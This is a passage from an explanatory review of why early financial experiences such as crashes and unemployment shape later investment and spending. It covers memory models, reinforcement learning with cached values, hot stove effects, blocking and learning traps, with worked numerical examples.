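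A later experiment, reported in *What makes depression babies different* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2024), therefore measured beliefs and preferences directly. The researchers paid investors according to how accurately they predicted the market, and measured their risk preferences separately. People who had lived through the crash again took less risk than people who had learned about it from graphs. Neither their expectations nor their risk preferences had discernibly changed, so the experiment did not explain the difference. Across participants, risk-taking was related to risk preferences and not to expectations.

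Two American experiments found effects of a similar size. *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (Safford, Sundali and Guerrero, 2018) reports that people who experienced a great crash held on average 6% less of their assets in stocks than those who did not. *Fear in Asset Allocation During and After Stock Market Crashes* (Guerrero, Stone and Sundali, 2012) used returns from the crash of 1929. Participants who started investing as prices began to fall put 8% less into stocks than those who started earlier and saw gains first. According to Lejarraga and colleagues, the sense of panic in that study came entirely from the men.

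These experiments make it harder to attribute the survey results to some other trait of the Depression generation. But participants played for small sums over a short time, so the experiments cannot show whether the caution would last for decades.

### Could people be learning rationally about disasters?

Long-lasting caution need not be a mistake. Malmendier describes a model by Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran in which people do not know how likely extreme events are and must estimate it from what has happened. Because such events are rare, one of them changes the estimate for a long time. Suppose there has been one crash in 100 years, so people estimate a 1% chance each year. If another crash comes the next year, the estimate rises to about 2%, and it returns to 1% only after 99 more years without a crash.

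This model explains persistence without any bias or change in preferences. Malmendier says it also explains recency, although a plain count like this one gives every year equal weight. A more serious problem is that the record is public, so everyone who knows it should revise their estimate by the same amount, whatever their age. That leaves no room for an experience effect. The model could explain differences between generations if young people did not know about earlier crashes, but ignorance would not explain the effect among US central bankers, who know the record.

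Domain specificity is also hard to explain on this account. Someone who learns that financial disasters are more common than they thought should become more careful with every asset that such a disaster would damage. The account could still hold if people overlook the connections between markets, but Malmendier finds this implausible for bankers and professional forecasters.

A more flexible rational learner might remember separate regimes, such as high and low inflation, and switch between them. This could explain why older people's inflation forecasts jumped first in 2021. Gennaioli and colleagues reject this explanation partly because young people caught up so quickly, which would have required them to learn a new regime after only a few months of high inflation. Regime switching also would not explain why people gave inconsistent forecasts when the survey question changed.

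*Investor Experiences and Financial Market Dynamics* (Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco, 2019) models investors who can see the whole history of company dividends but base their forecasts only on the years since their birth. Differences between generations lead them to trade with each other, and the model correctly predicts that trading rises when their experiences diverge. In the model, generations become more alike when investors give recent years much more weight, because everyone concentrates on the same few years. The model assumes that people give more weight to lived experience, so it cannot explain why they do.

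### Memories brought back by similar events

One explanation comes from theories of memory, in which a person may know the whole record and still base a decision on whatever comes to mind, usually something they have lived through. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a model in which people recall experiences similar to their present situation, as in the memory account of the 2021 inflation surge. For example, someone looking through a clothing catalogue on a cold day remembers other cold days and overestimates how useful a coat will be.

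Wachter and Kahana (2019), in *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions*, add a state of mind that changes gradually and carries over from one moment to the next. They call it context, and in their model it holds the person's estimate of what kind of world they are in, such as a crisis or normal times. It changes according to this rule:

new context = (1 − ζ) × old context + ζ × retrieved context

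The retrieved context is the average of the person's states of mind during similar past events, and ζ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight it gets in their new state of mind. Suppose that ζ is 0.3 and two investors both put the chance of being in a crisis at 10% before share prices fall sharply. If the first investor remembers only one similar fall, from a time when they put that chance at 80%, their estimate rises to 31%. If the second investor's only similar memory is from a time when they put it at 20%, their estimate rises to just 13%.

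The model then stores the new state of mind with the event. The first investor now links falling prices with a crisis estimate of about 56%, the average of 80% and 31%. Without the old memory's influence, the new fall would have been stored at 10%, and the average would have dropped to 45%. Each time an early experience comes to mind, it influences the new memory, so later, milder events correct the estimate more slowly. The effect of early experience can therefore persist even though people also remember recent events more easily.

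Some evidence supports memory effects of this kind. Wachter and Kahana cite research showing that stock analysts forecast lower earnings on the anniversaries of terrorist attacks, when nothing about the companies has changed. In *Evidence on Retrieved Context*, Goetzmann, Watanabe and Watanabe tested the model on the Livingston Survey, a long-running survey of economists' forecasts. Historical precedents for current conditions helped explain the forecasts, especially the most extreme ones, beyond what recent data could. But most experience effects appear in surveys with no obvious reminder of a crash, so the evidence on reminders supports the memory mechanism more directly than it explains the decades of caution.

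Memory models account well for why knowing about past events does not cancel the effect of living through different ones, because looking up a fact does not change which memories come to mind first. They can also explain domain specificity, since news about shares should bring back memories of shares. But nobody has settled what counts as similar. Wachter and Kahana apply their model to the horror-film experiment, where fear from a film affected choices about money. If a film can do that, it is unclear why a stock market crash should leave people's attitude to bonds unchanged. Memory models can explain both results after the event, but they have not yet predicted either.

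Malmendier suggests one way to test the idea. People may keep shares and bonds apart in their minds because each has its own analysts and news coverage. If so, a bad experience in one market should carry over more easily to the other in countries or periods where the two were less separate.

### Does the brain explain it?

Malmendier looks to neuroscience for a deeper explanation. Experience changes synapses, the connections between brain cells. Repeated stimulation strengthens a synapse for a long time, and the brain gradually removes synapses it rarely uses. A young child has perhaps 15,000 synapses for each cell in the outer layer of the brain, and about half of them are gone by adulthood. Under the synaptic tagging hypothesis, earlier activity also marks some synapses so that later changes to them last longer.

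She relates these processes to all four features of experience effects. Strengthened connections would preserve old experiences, and the loss of unused connections would give recent experiences more weight. The changes are specific to particular experiences rather than to risk in general, and they happen in experts' brains too.

Malmendier calls it "necessarily daring" to connect molecular processes to beliefs and choices. Present technology cannot trace an experience to a change in the brain and then to a decision to sell shares. She accepts that psychologists' older idea of availability, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, leads to similar conclusions. She hopes neuroscience will eventually explain why some experiences come to mind more easily than others.

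A more basic difficulty is that reading about a crash also changes the brain, since otherwise nobody could remember what they had read. Synaptic change happens with both lived and second-hand knowledge, so it cannot by itself explain why one has more influence than the other. It also does not clearly predict that recent experiences have more influence, because, as Malmendier notes, the brain changes more readily early in life, which might give some childhood experiences extra weight. The neuroscience is compatible with the four features, but it would also have been compatible with quite different ones.

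### Forecasts and portfolios draw on different pasts

Malmendier reports that investors rely too heavily on prices from recent months or the past year when they predict returns. Their decisions about whether to own shares depend heavily on much older returns. At the US estimate of λ = 1.3, last year's return has less than 5% of the weight for a 50-year-old, and returns from more than ten years ago have about 60%. This difference is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people form a single forecast and then invest according to it.

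The difference between forecasts and portfolios is one of degree, since lifetime returns also predicted forecasts in the Gallup surveys. Inertia may explain part of it, because many people leave their portfolios alone for years. But a model with a single set of weights on past returns cannot match both the forecasts and the portfolios. If the weights favour the past year, old crashes should hardly affect who owns shares. If the weights are spread over decades, forecasts should react less to the latest returns than they do.

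A lasting change in risk preferences could explain the gap, but it would have to apply to shares and not to bonds. Memory could also explain it if a survey question and an investment decision brought different experiences to mind. Gennaioli and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person buys gold after hearing about the risk of inflation but ignores that risk when choosing a car. Neither explanation accounts for why survey answers would depend more on recent years and investment decisions more on distant ones. Distant returns seem to affect what people buy, but mostly not through the forecasts they give when asked.

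## Can stored action values explain why old experience lasts?

An old crash can affect what someone buys without affecting their forecast if it has changed the value they attach to holding shares. A learner can store an estimate of how good an action is, called a cached value, and use it without recomputing the action's consequences. Barberis and Jin model investors who use both forecasts and cached values. Earlier research had applied this combination almost entirely to choices in laboratory experiments.

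### How the model works

Once a year, a simulated investor chooses what share of their savings to hold in the stock market, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The rest stays in cash, which earns nothing. The model-free system keeps a score, Q, for each of the eleven allocations, and every score starts at zero. At the end of the year, the Q-learning rule updates the score of the allocation the investor held:

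new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q − old Q)

The reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's return, which is close to the percentage gain or loss when changes are small. The learning rate is α, and the term in brackets is the reward prediction error. The highest score on the list stands in for what the investor can expect to earn in later years, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those years count.

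The investor does not always pick the allocation with the highest score. The choice is random, with better odds for higher scores:

probability of an allocation = e^(β × its Q) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × Q) over all allocations)

The investor is equally likely to pick any allocation when β is 0, and almost always picks the one with the highest score when β is very large. Trying an allocation with a lower score is called exploration, and it lets the investor test whether that score is still right.

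The model-based system assigns a probability to each past market return. When it observes a new return, it gives that return a probability of α and multiplies the older probabilities by 1 − α. It then uses these probabilities to calculate what every allocation should earn, including those the investor has never tried.

The investor's final score for each allocation is a weighted average of the two:

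combined Q = w × model-based Q + (1 − w) × model-free Q

### Three years by hand

Suppose an investor can hold only all cash, half shares or all shares. The learning rate is 0.5, and the investor looks only one year ahead (γ = 0), so the reward is that year's gain or loss. In the first year the investor puts everything in shares, and the market falls by 20%. The prediction error is −20, so the score for all shares drops to −10. The investor then holds half in shares for two years, while the market rises by 20% and then 30%.

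| Year | Market return | Allocation held | Reward | Q, all cash | Q, half shares | Q, all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −20% | All shares | −20 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | +20% | Half shares | +10 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| 3 | +30% | Half shares | +15 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The score for holding only shares is still −10 at the end, although shares gained 20% and then 30% in the last two years. It would change only after another year fully invested in shares.

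The model-based calculation gives a very different answer. The three returns, from oldest to newest, now have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the investor expects the market to return 15%. The three allocations are then worth 0, 7.5 and 15, and the best choice is to hold only shares.

With equal weight on the two systems, the combined scores are 0, 8.75 and 2.5. If β is 30 and we write returns as decimals, the investor chooses half shares about 82% of the time and all shares about 13% of the time. If asked for a forecast, the investor would give an optimistic one, and the person asking might wonder why the investor did not buy more shares.

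Barberis and Jin's full model also spreads part of each update to similar allocations, which they call generalization. In one of their examples, an investor held 70% in shares during a 17% fall, and the score for that allocation dropped to −0.065. The scores for 60% and 80% dropped to −0.015, and those further away did not noticeably change. Four years later, the score for 70% was still −0.065. In a parallel example with the same returns, the model-based values of all eleven allocations changed every year.

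### Why old returns fade slowly

Barberis and Jin show how much difference this makes in a simplified version of the model, with only two allocations, all cash and all shares, and γ set to 0. They calculate how much a past return affects the investor's choice today. In the model-based system, the effect is multiplied by 1 − α for each year further back. In the model-free system, it is multiplied by 1 − αp, where p is the long-run probability that the investor chooses shares. The factor includes p because the score for shares changes only in years when the investor holds them.

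If α and p are both 0.5, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.75. A return from ten years ago then has about 0.1% of the latest return's influence in the model-based system and about 6% in the model-free one.

Barberis and Jin simulated the full model with 300,000 investors, who each observed 30 years of market history and then invested for 30 years. Each investor had a different random series of returns. They then measured how the final allocations depended on each of the last 30 returns. They repeated this for 150 parameter settings, half with only the model-based system and half with only the model-free one.

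The weights on past returns decayed at an average rate of 0.79 a year in the model-based system and 0.07 in the model-free one. A return loses more than half its weight each year at the first rate, and about 7% a year, or half in ten years, at the second. The model-based weights decayed faster in all 75 matched pairs of settings.

Good years lead model-free investors to hold more shares on average. A good year raises the score of whatever allocation an investor held, even if that was only 20% in shares. But an investor with 80% in shares earns more that year, so the score for 80% rises by more.

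In most settings the model-free system still gives recent returns more weight than distant ones, but the order can reverse when investors explore very little or generalize strongly across allocations. Exploration falls as β rises. At β = 30, investors who combine the two systems choose the top-scoring allocation about half the time. With β above 80, model-free investors often settle early on whatever first did well, and the weights rise with distance for more than half of the 30 years. With strong generalization, if a new investor holds 80% in shares during a good year, the scores for everything from about 60% to 100% rise, and the investor may stay in that range for decades.

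A simple reward learner can show either recency or primacy, depending on how much it explores and generalizes. Barberis and Jin estimate β at 20 for real investors, which is on the recency side.

### From stored values to experience effects

The model-free system learns only from rewards the investor receives, so it starts learning when the investor enters the market. The model-based system can also use earlier returns, because anyone can look them up on a chart. This difference produces experience effects in the model.

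To test this, Barberis and Jin simulated six groups of investors who entered the market five years apart, using 600 parameter settings. They counted an experience effect if, among the returns a group had experienced, recent ones counted for more than earlier ones, and if the first return the group experienced counted for clearly more than the one just before it entered.

None of the 120 settings produced an experience effect when investors used only the model-based system, but almost all did when investors gave the two systems equal weight. Fewer did when investors used only the model-free system, because distant returns sometimes counted for more than recent ones.

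The model also reproduces the finding that investors' forecasts depend more on recent returns than their portfolio allocations do. Barberis and Jin fitted the weighting formula to investors' forecasts in Gallup surveys from 1996 to 2011 and found a λ of about 37, compared with 1.3 for share ownership. For someone with 30 years of experience, last year's return would have about 72% of the weight in a forecast but about 7% in the decision to own shares. The simulations showed the same pattern in all 480 settings that gave the model-free system any weight.

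For the same reason, allocations respond only weakly to forecasts. In the survey by Giglio and colleagues, investors who expected the market to return one percentage point more held only about one percentage point more of their portfolio in shares, far less than standard portfolio theory predicts. The simulated response is similar when the two systems have equal weight.

Inattention is a rival explanation, so Barberis and Jin built three models of inattentive investors. These models could explain why people leave their portfolios alone, but they did not reproduce experience effects. In the models, new investors pay attention when they enter the market, so they take account of the return just before entry, but they may not be paying attention a year later. They therefore tend to give more weight to the return just before they entered than to the first one they experienced, which is the opposite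 of an experience effect.

The results also do not depend on a constant learning rate in the model-free system. Barberis and Jin tried a more rational version that scores each allocation by the average return it has brought so far. It still produced experience effects and the gap between forecasts and portfolios, but it fitted the data less closely. The model-based system did need a constant learning rate. Without one, investors' forecasts weighted all past returns equally, which does not match survey evidence.

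Cached values fit some of the earlier evidence well. Each value belongs to a particular action, so a loss on shares need not lower the value of holding bonds, which would explain domain specificity. Learning only from one's own rewards would also explain why the Danish heirs reacted far more to their own losses than to their relatives' losses. A lower value for holding shares could explain why living through a crash reduced risk-taking in the 2024 experiment by Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig without discernibly changing forecasts or risk preferences, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

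Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Barberis and Jin's model, in which someone who holds only cash gets a reward of zero whatever the market does. A Depression baby who owned no shares would therefore have learned nothing from the crash through the model-free system, but Malmendier and Nagel's measure counts the crash as experience. The model also cannot explain why the inflation that households and central bankers have lived through affects their forecasts, because the model-free system makes no forecasts.

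Barberis and Jin's model differs from the usual account, Malmendier and Nagel's formula, in what it predicts for an investor who held very few shares during a boom. The formula predicts that the boom will lead this person to hold more. In the model, the small holding also did well, so the investor may be content to keep it. To test this, researchers would need to know what the same people held and earned over many years.

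Barberis and Jin estimate that investors put a weight of 0.38 on the model-based system and 0.62 on the model-free one. They chose the parameters to match investors' forecasts, the weak link between forecasts and holdings, and Malmendier and Nagel's weights. One set of parameters can therefore fit all three facts, but this fit is not independent evidence that investors learn this way.

### Do people really learn this way?

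The independent evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience. The best-known experiment is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants first choose A or B. Choosing A leads to a choice between C and D 70% of the time and a choice between E and F 30% of the time. These probabilities are reversed for B. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly gets the choice between E and F, picks E and wins. A model-free learner will tend to choose A again, because A came before a win. A model-based learner will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to E.

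Participants showed both tendencies. Daw and colleagues estimated that participants gave the model-free system about 60% of the weight. That is close to Barberis and Jin's 62% for investors, but the tasks are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

Charness and Levin found a similar tendency in an experiment where winning on the left was a sign that the right would be the better choice next time. Participants stayed with the left in nearly half of their decisions.

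Brain scans provide further support. Many studies have found that activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, follows the reward prediction errors of a model-free learner. Barberis and Jin also cite a 2016 experiment by Dunne and colleagues that compared first-hand experience with observation. Participants played slot machines and watched other people play, and the model-free prediction error appeared in the ventral striatum only when they played. Dunne and colleagues suggest that the model-free system may learn only from rewards people receive themselves.

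If that is right, it would explain why reading about a crash has less effect than losing money in one. But other scanning studies have found prediction errors in people who were only watching, including in the neighbouring dorsal striatum. Watching someone win at a slot machine is also very different from hearing a parent talk about the 1930s.

Barberis and Jin acknowledge that Feher da Silva and colleagues question some of the evidence for the two-system framework. These critics suggest that people in the two-step task may be switching between different model-based strategies, which could look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. They also argue that flawed analyses produced some of the earlier reports of model-free signals in the ventral striatum. Barberis and Jin reply that the critics offer no concrete alternative and that the framework remains the leading one. That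 is a reason to keep using it, but it does not answer the criticism of the brain-scan analyses.

Another difficulty is that experimenters and computer modellers treat habits differently. Collingwood (2025) points out that experimenters define a habit as a response formed by regularly repeating an action in the same setting, whatever the outcome. Computer models mostly represent habits with model-free learning, which depends on reward. The difference affects how long old behaviour should last, because a bad result lowers a cached value but might have no effect on a habit that depends only on repetition. Someone who has kept their savings in cash for 20 years may be doing so partly because they always have.

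### Spending after unemployment

Cached values might also explain why people who have been unemployed go on spending less. Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulates households that decide every quarter how much to spend and save. Each household uses a small neural network to estimate how much any given amount of savings will be worth to it in future. These estimates initially match the rational solution, which a household would calculate if it knew the true risk of unemployment and could plan perfectly. The household then learns only from its own experience, through a form of Q-learning in which each prediction error adjusts the network. Any later departure from rational behaviour must therefore come from that experience and the way the household learns.

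Kaplowitz uses this model to explain two facts that are hard to reconcile. The first is the lower spending that Malmendier and Shen found. The second is how unemployed people spent the extra $600 a week that the US government added to their benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ganong and colleagues found that people who previously had little savings spent 53 cents of each extra dollar, while those who previously had more spent 29 cents. The benefits were large enough that neither group was short of cash at the time, so the usual reason poorer people spend more of a windfall did not apply.

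In the simulation, households with more past unemployment spend less, as in the data. Unemployed households that started with below-median savings spend 50% of a transfer two years later, compared with 34% for unemployed households that started with more savings.

Both results depend on how a neural network generalizes. Suppose a network assigns values of 10, 14 and 17 to savings of 1, 2 and 3 units. A household with 1 unit then loses its job, a worse outcome than the network predicted. The update lowers the estimate most at 1 unit and less at higher levels, so the values might fall to 8, 13 and 16.5.

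The second unit of savings now seems to add 5 instead of 4, and the third 3.5 instead of 3. Saving looks more worthwhile, so the household spends less. But the benefit of saving also drops off faster, because the third unit now adds 1.5 less than the second instead of 1 less. When a transfer arrives, the household soon reaches a level where further saving seems less worthwhile, so it spends more of the money.

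A change in beliefs alone does not have this effect. Kaplowitz tests this with a household that overestimates its chances of losing a job, or of staying unemployed, by about half. The household recalculates its whole plan and saves more at every level of wealth, which matches the first fact. But its caution also makes its spending rise more slowly with wealth, so it spends less of any transfer than a household with accurate beliefs. In the data, people who previously had little in savings spend more of a transfer.

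The match is less impressive in detail. The figures of 0.50 and 0.34 come from only 50 simulated households, and the difference between them is only marginally significant. The groups also differ in their starting savings, not directly in their past unemployment. When Kaplowitz sorts the households by their savings after at least 15 quarters of learning, there is no clear difference between the groups. Past unemployment also affects spending much less in the simulation than in the data, with a coefficient of −0.038 compared with Malmendier and Shen's −0.280. Some of that gap may arise because the simulation uses quarterly data and their survey data come from every second year.

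The effects do not seem to be permanent. In one long run, the household's spending had moved away from the rational solution after 10 quarters, but most of the systematic difference had gone by quarter 240. A single run is not enough to show that this always happens. And 240 quarters is 60 years, so the effects could last for a real household's whole adult life.

Other neural-network learners may never recover. Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, simulates savers who learn by working out what past spending would have made them happier. Some fall into lasting traps in which they save nothing or far too much. Such mistakes lower the average agent's welfare by as much as losing about a tenth of its spending would. Kuriksha finds that the agents can learn to save almost perfectly if they learn enough from experience about the situations they might face, but their mistakes often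 push them into situations they know little about. For example, agents from poor families learn to manage small savings well but are more likely to save too much if they become rich.

### Choosing when to think again

Barberis and Jin's investors always give each system a fixed weight. People may instead reconsider a decision when they feel unsure and otherwise rely on experience. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) models this. The agent knows how its world works but has not found the best plan, much as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Learning from experience takes no mental effort, because each outcome automatically updates the agent's estimates. Reasoning does take effort, but it gives the agent further information about what its options are worth.

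The agent keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is, and reasons only when the uncertainty is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reasoning ÷ benefit of being more certain

If the cost of reasoning is 2 and the benefit is 4, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with an uncertainty of 0.8 will reason until its uncertainty falls to 0.5, while an agent with an uncertainty of 0.3 will act on its existing estimate without reasoning. If this cost were zero, the agent would work out the best plan completely. The agent also experiments less as it becomes more certain, so the equivalent of β rises with experience instead of staying fixed.

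Old experience can also last because long experience of a situation lowers uncertainty, so people are least likely to rethink the decisions they have made most often. Kuriksha describes a similar effect in an earlier model by Ilut and Valchev, where agents stick to wrong guesses in situations that come up often. Kuriksha cautions that this effect may depend on the model's assumptions about how much effort thinking takes and how agents' situations are distributed.

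Ilut and Valchev assume that the world does not change, but their equations also suggest a problem if it does. Each outcome lowers the agent's uncertainty by an amount that does not depend on how surprising the outcome was. A run of bad results would gradually lower the agent's estimate of an action without making the agent less certain. An agent that became confident under the old conditions could keep correcting its estimates slowly without ever stopping to reason about them.

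Utility, meaning what the agent ultimately cares about, is fixed in all of these models. Barberis and Jin's investors always try to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, and Kaplowitz's households always get the same satisfaction from a given amount of spending. Experience changes only their estimates of how well an action will serve those aims, so an old crash can affect behaviour for decades without changing anyone's preferences. But fixed utility also limits what the models can explain, because an agent that calculated the value of a gamble with known odds would give the same answer before and after a financial crisis, and the Italian bank clients did not.

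## When does later evidence fail to correct an early valuation?

A stored value is an estimate, so later evidence should be able to correct it. A learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 corrects most of the error in a value within about twenty tries. But the error can last much longer if the learner stops trying the action, its learning rate has fallen, it still gets the outcome it expects, or it ignores the feature that would reveal the error.

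### When the learner stops trying

Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. If they overestimate an option, they try it again and discover the error, but if they underestimate it, they stay away and never learn that they were wrong. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove won't jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

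Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky option gives +3 or −2 with equal probability. The risky option is the better choice because its average reward is 0.5. A learner starts with an estimate of 0 for the risky option, has a learning rate of 0.5, and stops choosing that option once the estimate is negative.

1. Half of all learners lose on the first draw. Their estimate falls to −1 and they drop the option.
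2. The other half win, and their estimate rises to 1.5. Half of these lose on the second draw, which takes their estimate to −0.25, and they drop it too.

After two rounds, 75% of learners have abandoned the better option, and after ten rounds about 97% have. Eventually they all do, because two losses in a row are always enough to make a learner abandon it. Learners who weighted all their outcomes equally would do better, but about three-quarters of them would still abandon the option eventually.

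Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that the bias persists even with optimal learning, so a learner who is indifferent to risk may still come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. Someone who avoids shares after an early loss may therefore seem risk-averse without being so.

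The bias can appear even when learners keep trying an option, if they try it less after poor early results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The true average is zero, yet about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. Ten more outcomes typically reduce a first average of +1 to about 0.17, while one more outcome only moves a first average of −1 to about −0.67. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling, so one cure is to keep trying unpromising options occasionally.

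Another way to correct the valuation is to show learners what the option they rejected would have paid, which psychologists call a forgone payoff. In the example with +3 and −2, the learner's estimate would then update every round, whichever option the learner chose. The estimate would be positive in about 60% of rounds, so the learner would keep returning to the risky option. With a lower learning rate, the estimate would stay close to 0.5 and the learner would choose the risky option nearly every time.

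People benefit less from seeing forgone payoffs than this simple learner does. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) asked people to choose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a gamble that paid 500 or nothing. For some participants, the chance of winning the gamble rose steadily from 1% to 100%, so the gamble became the better choice halfway through. In the second half, those who saw only their own outcomes made the better choice 44% of the time, and those who also saw forgone payoffs did so 52% of the time. When the chance of winning fell instead, the figures were 67% and 64%. Seeing forgone payoffs narrowed the gap between rising and falling odds but did not close it, so missing information does not seem to be the whole problem.

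The laboratory evidence for the hot stove effect is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, gave 42 students 400 choices between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. They chose the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Four students tried the gamble only once or twice. But Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that researchers have found the effect hard to produce in experiments with a single risky option.

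People who own no shares can see forgone payoffs too, because the news reports market returns. If they learned as much from these reports as from their own gains and losses, one bad experience should not keep them out of the market for decades. In Barberis and Jin's model, though, the news changes only an investor's forecast, not the stored value of holding shares. Real non-investors probably do update that value from the news, but less than they would from their own returns, like the participants who saw forgone payoffs and adapted only partly.

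### When the learning rate has fallen

A learner can keep trying an action and still be slow to correct its estimate of that action's value. Under the θ/age rule, each new outcome has less effect than the last. If we count trials instead of years, the learning rate on trial n is θ/n.

Suppose an action brings a steady reward for N trials, long enough for the learner's estimate to match it, and then brings nothing. The old estimate then shrinks in the same way as the weight of an old event under the θ/age rule. After M more trials:

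surviving share of the old value ≈ (N ÷ (N + M))^θ

If θ is 1, an action keeps half of its old value after it has been useless for as many trials as it was useful. The table compares this with a constant learning rate, for an action that was useful for 100 trials.

| Trials since the action stopped being useful | θ = 1 | θ = 3 | Constant rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 75% | 35% |
| 44 | 69% | 33% | just under 1% |
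| 100 | 50% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 900 | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Whether the old value still drives behaviour depends on what the other actions are worth. If the old action used to be worth 1 and another is worth 0.3, a learner that always picks the action with the higher estimated value will switch once its estimate for the old action falls below 0.3. That takes 12 trials at the constant rate, about 50 if θ is 3, and more than 230 if θ is 1. Each unrewarded trial lowers the estimate, so the learner will eventually switch, but the delay grows with the length of the early training. After a long enough early stage, it could exceed any realistic period of correction.

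In a stable world, a falling learning rate makes estimates more accurate by averaging over more outcomes, but it slows adaptation when the world changes. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups made better choices than individuals in stable conditions but adapted less well after a sudden change, perhaps because groups remember more of the past.

In their own experiment, Konstantinidis and colleagues estimated a learning rate for each participant. Among people who saw only their own outcomes, the typical rate was 0.06 when the odds stayed the same, 0.22 when they rose and 0.30 when they fell. People who chose well in the last 30 rounds also had higher rates. These estimates come from the same choices they are meant to explain, so a higher rate is partly another way of describing faster adaptation.

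Raising the learning rate when conditions change corrects an outdated valuation, but the learner usually has to notice the change first. Participants who could report afterwards that the odds had changed made better choices, especially when the gamble had improved.

Early success may also reduce the effect of later losses. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), people who had unusual early success were less likely to switch after a run of losses, and their odds of locking into a choice were about 2.2 times as high. The paper proposes that early success changes how strongly bad news affects behaviour. The difference in sensitivity to losses was only just statistically significant, and the paper interprets the lock-in as reversible. The finding still complements the hot stove effect, which explains why people avoid good options but not why they persist with bad ones.

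### When the outcome still matches the prediction

A learner that corrects its estimates by prediction error learns nothing from an outcome it fully expected. The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated a consequence of this in the late 1960s. He taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. When he later presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, while rats that had met the noise and the light together from the start feared it. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rats had learned about the noise blocked learning about the light.

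Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a rule in which all the cues present share one prediction:

change in a cue's value = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the values of all cues present)

Suppose the shock counts as 1 and the noise already has a value of 1. When the light first appears with the noise, its value is 0, so the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. The light's value therefore stays at 0 however often the rat sees it with the noise and the shock. If both cues had started at 0 and been equally noticeable, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5.

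Blocking protects an early valuation because the cue first credited with an outcome keeps the credit even when something else now produces that outcome. For example, an investor may have learned to credit a fund manager for good returns. If the whole market then starts rising, the fund keeps doing well, as the investor expected, so the investor has no reason to change their mind about the manager.

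The agent in the key maze could have a similar problem. If someone unlocks all the chests but the agent still fetches a key on the way to each one, it gets the reward it expected each time, so no negative prediction error lowers the value of the key. The agent has to reach a chest without carrying a key to discover that the key is useless.

Separating the two cues fixes this. If the light comes without the noise and a shock follows, the error is 1 and the rat starts to learn about the light. If the noise comes alone and no shock follows, the noise loses value. A surprising change in the outcome also helps. Kamin found that rats did learn about the light if he made the shock stronger when he introduced the light. The formula predicts this because the noise no longer accounts for the whole outcome.

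Blocking may also have another cause. Rich and Gureckis mention it as a case in which learning to ignore something slows later learning. If so, a surprise might not be enough, because the learner would first have to start noticing the ignored cue again.

### When the learner ignores what matters

Attention can also help a false belief persist. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. They introduced one such trap in their 2015 paper, using a game about bees.

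Participants played beekeepers who decided whether to collect honey from a series of hives. Before each decision they saw a cartoon bee. The bees varied in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae, and only those with a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and spots, were dangerous. Collecting honey earned participants 2 cents if the bee was friendly and cost them 10 cents if it was dangerous. Avoiding a hive cost nothing.

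Someone stung by a spotted bee with two legs may decide that all two-legged bees are dangerous. This rule prevents any more stings, so it seems to work. But the person never visits the striped two-legged bees, and so never learns that they are friendly.

Half of the 101 participants found out whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to collect its honey. The others found out every time. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group also kept more closely to a rule based on one feature.

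Rich and Gureckis used a computer model to test the role of attention. When the model could learn which features to attend to and got feedback only on the bees it approached, it kept avoiding some friendly bees. This lasting avoidance disappeared when they switched off the learning of attention, and also when the model got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. With feedback on every bee, selective attention improved performance. The trap therefore arises only when attention is narrow and the learner's own choices determine what evidence it gets.

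The order of early experience can make the trap more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) controlled the first 24 bees that participants saw in a similar game. In one version, participants saw dangerous bees before they had seen every kind of safe bee, so a single feature seemed to separate safe bees from dangerous ones. When feedback was given only on the bees they approached, 42.7% of these participants were using a one-feature rule at the end, compared with 21.3% of those who saw the bees in random order.

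This is experimental evidence that early experience can have a lasting effect, because every participant later had many chances to meet every kind of bee. But early experience mattered much less when participants got feedback on every bee. Only 8% of them ended up in the trap, even after the misleading start. An order designed to prevent the trap did not increase the number of people who learned the correct rule.

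### When the world changes during a trap

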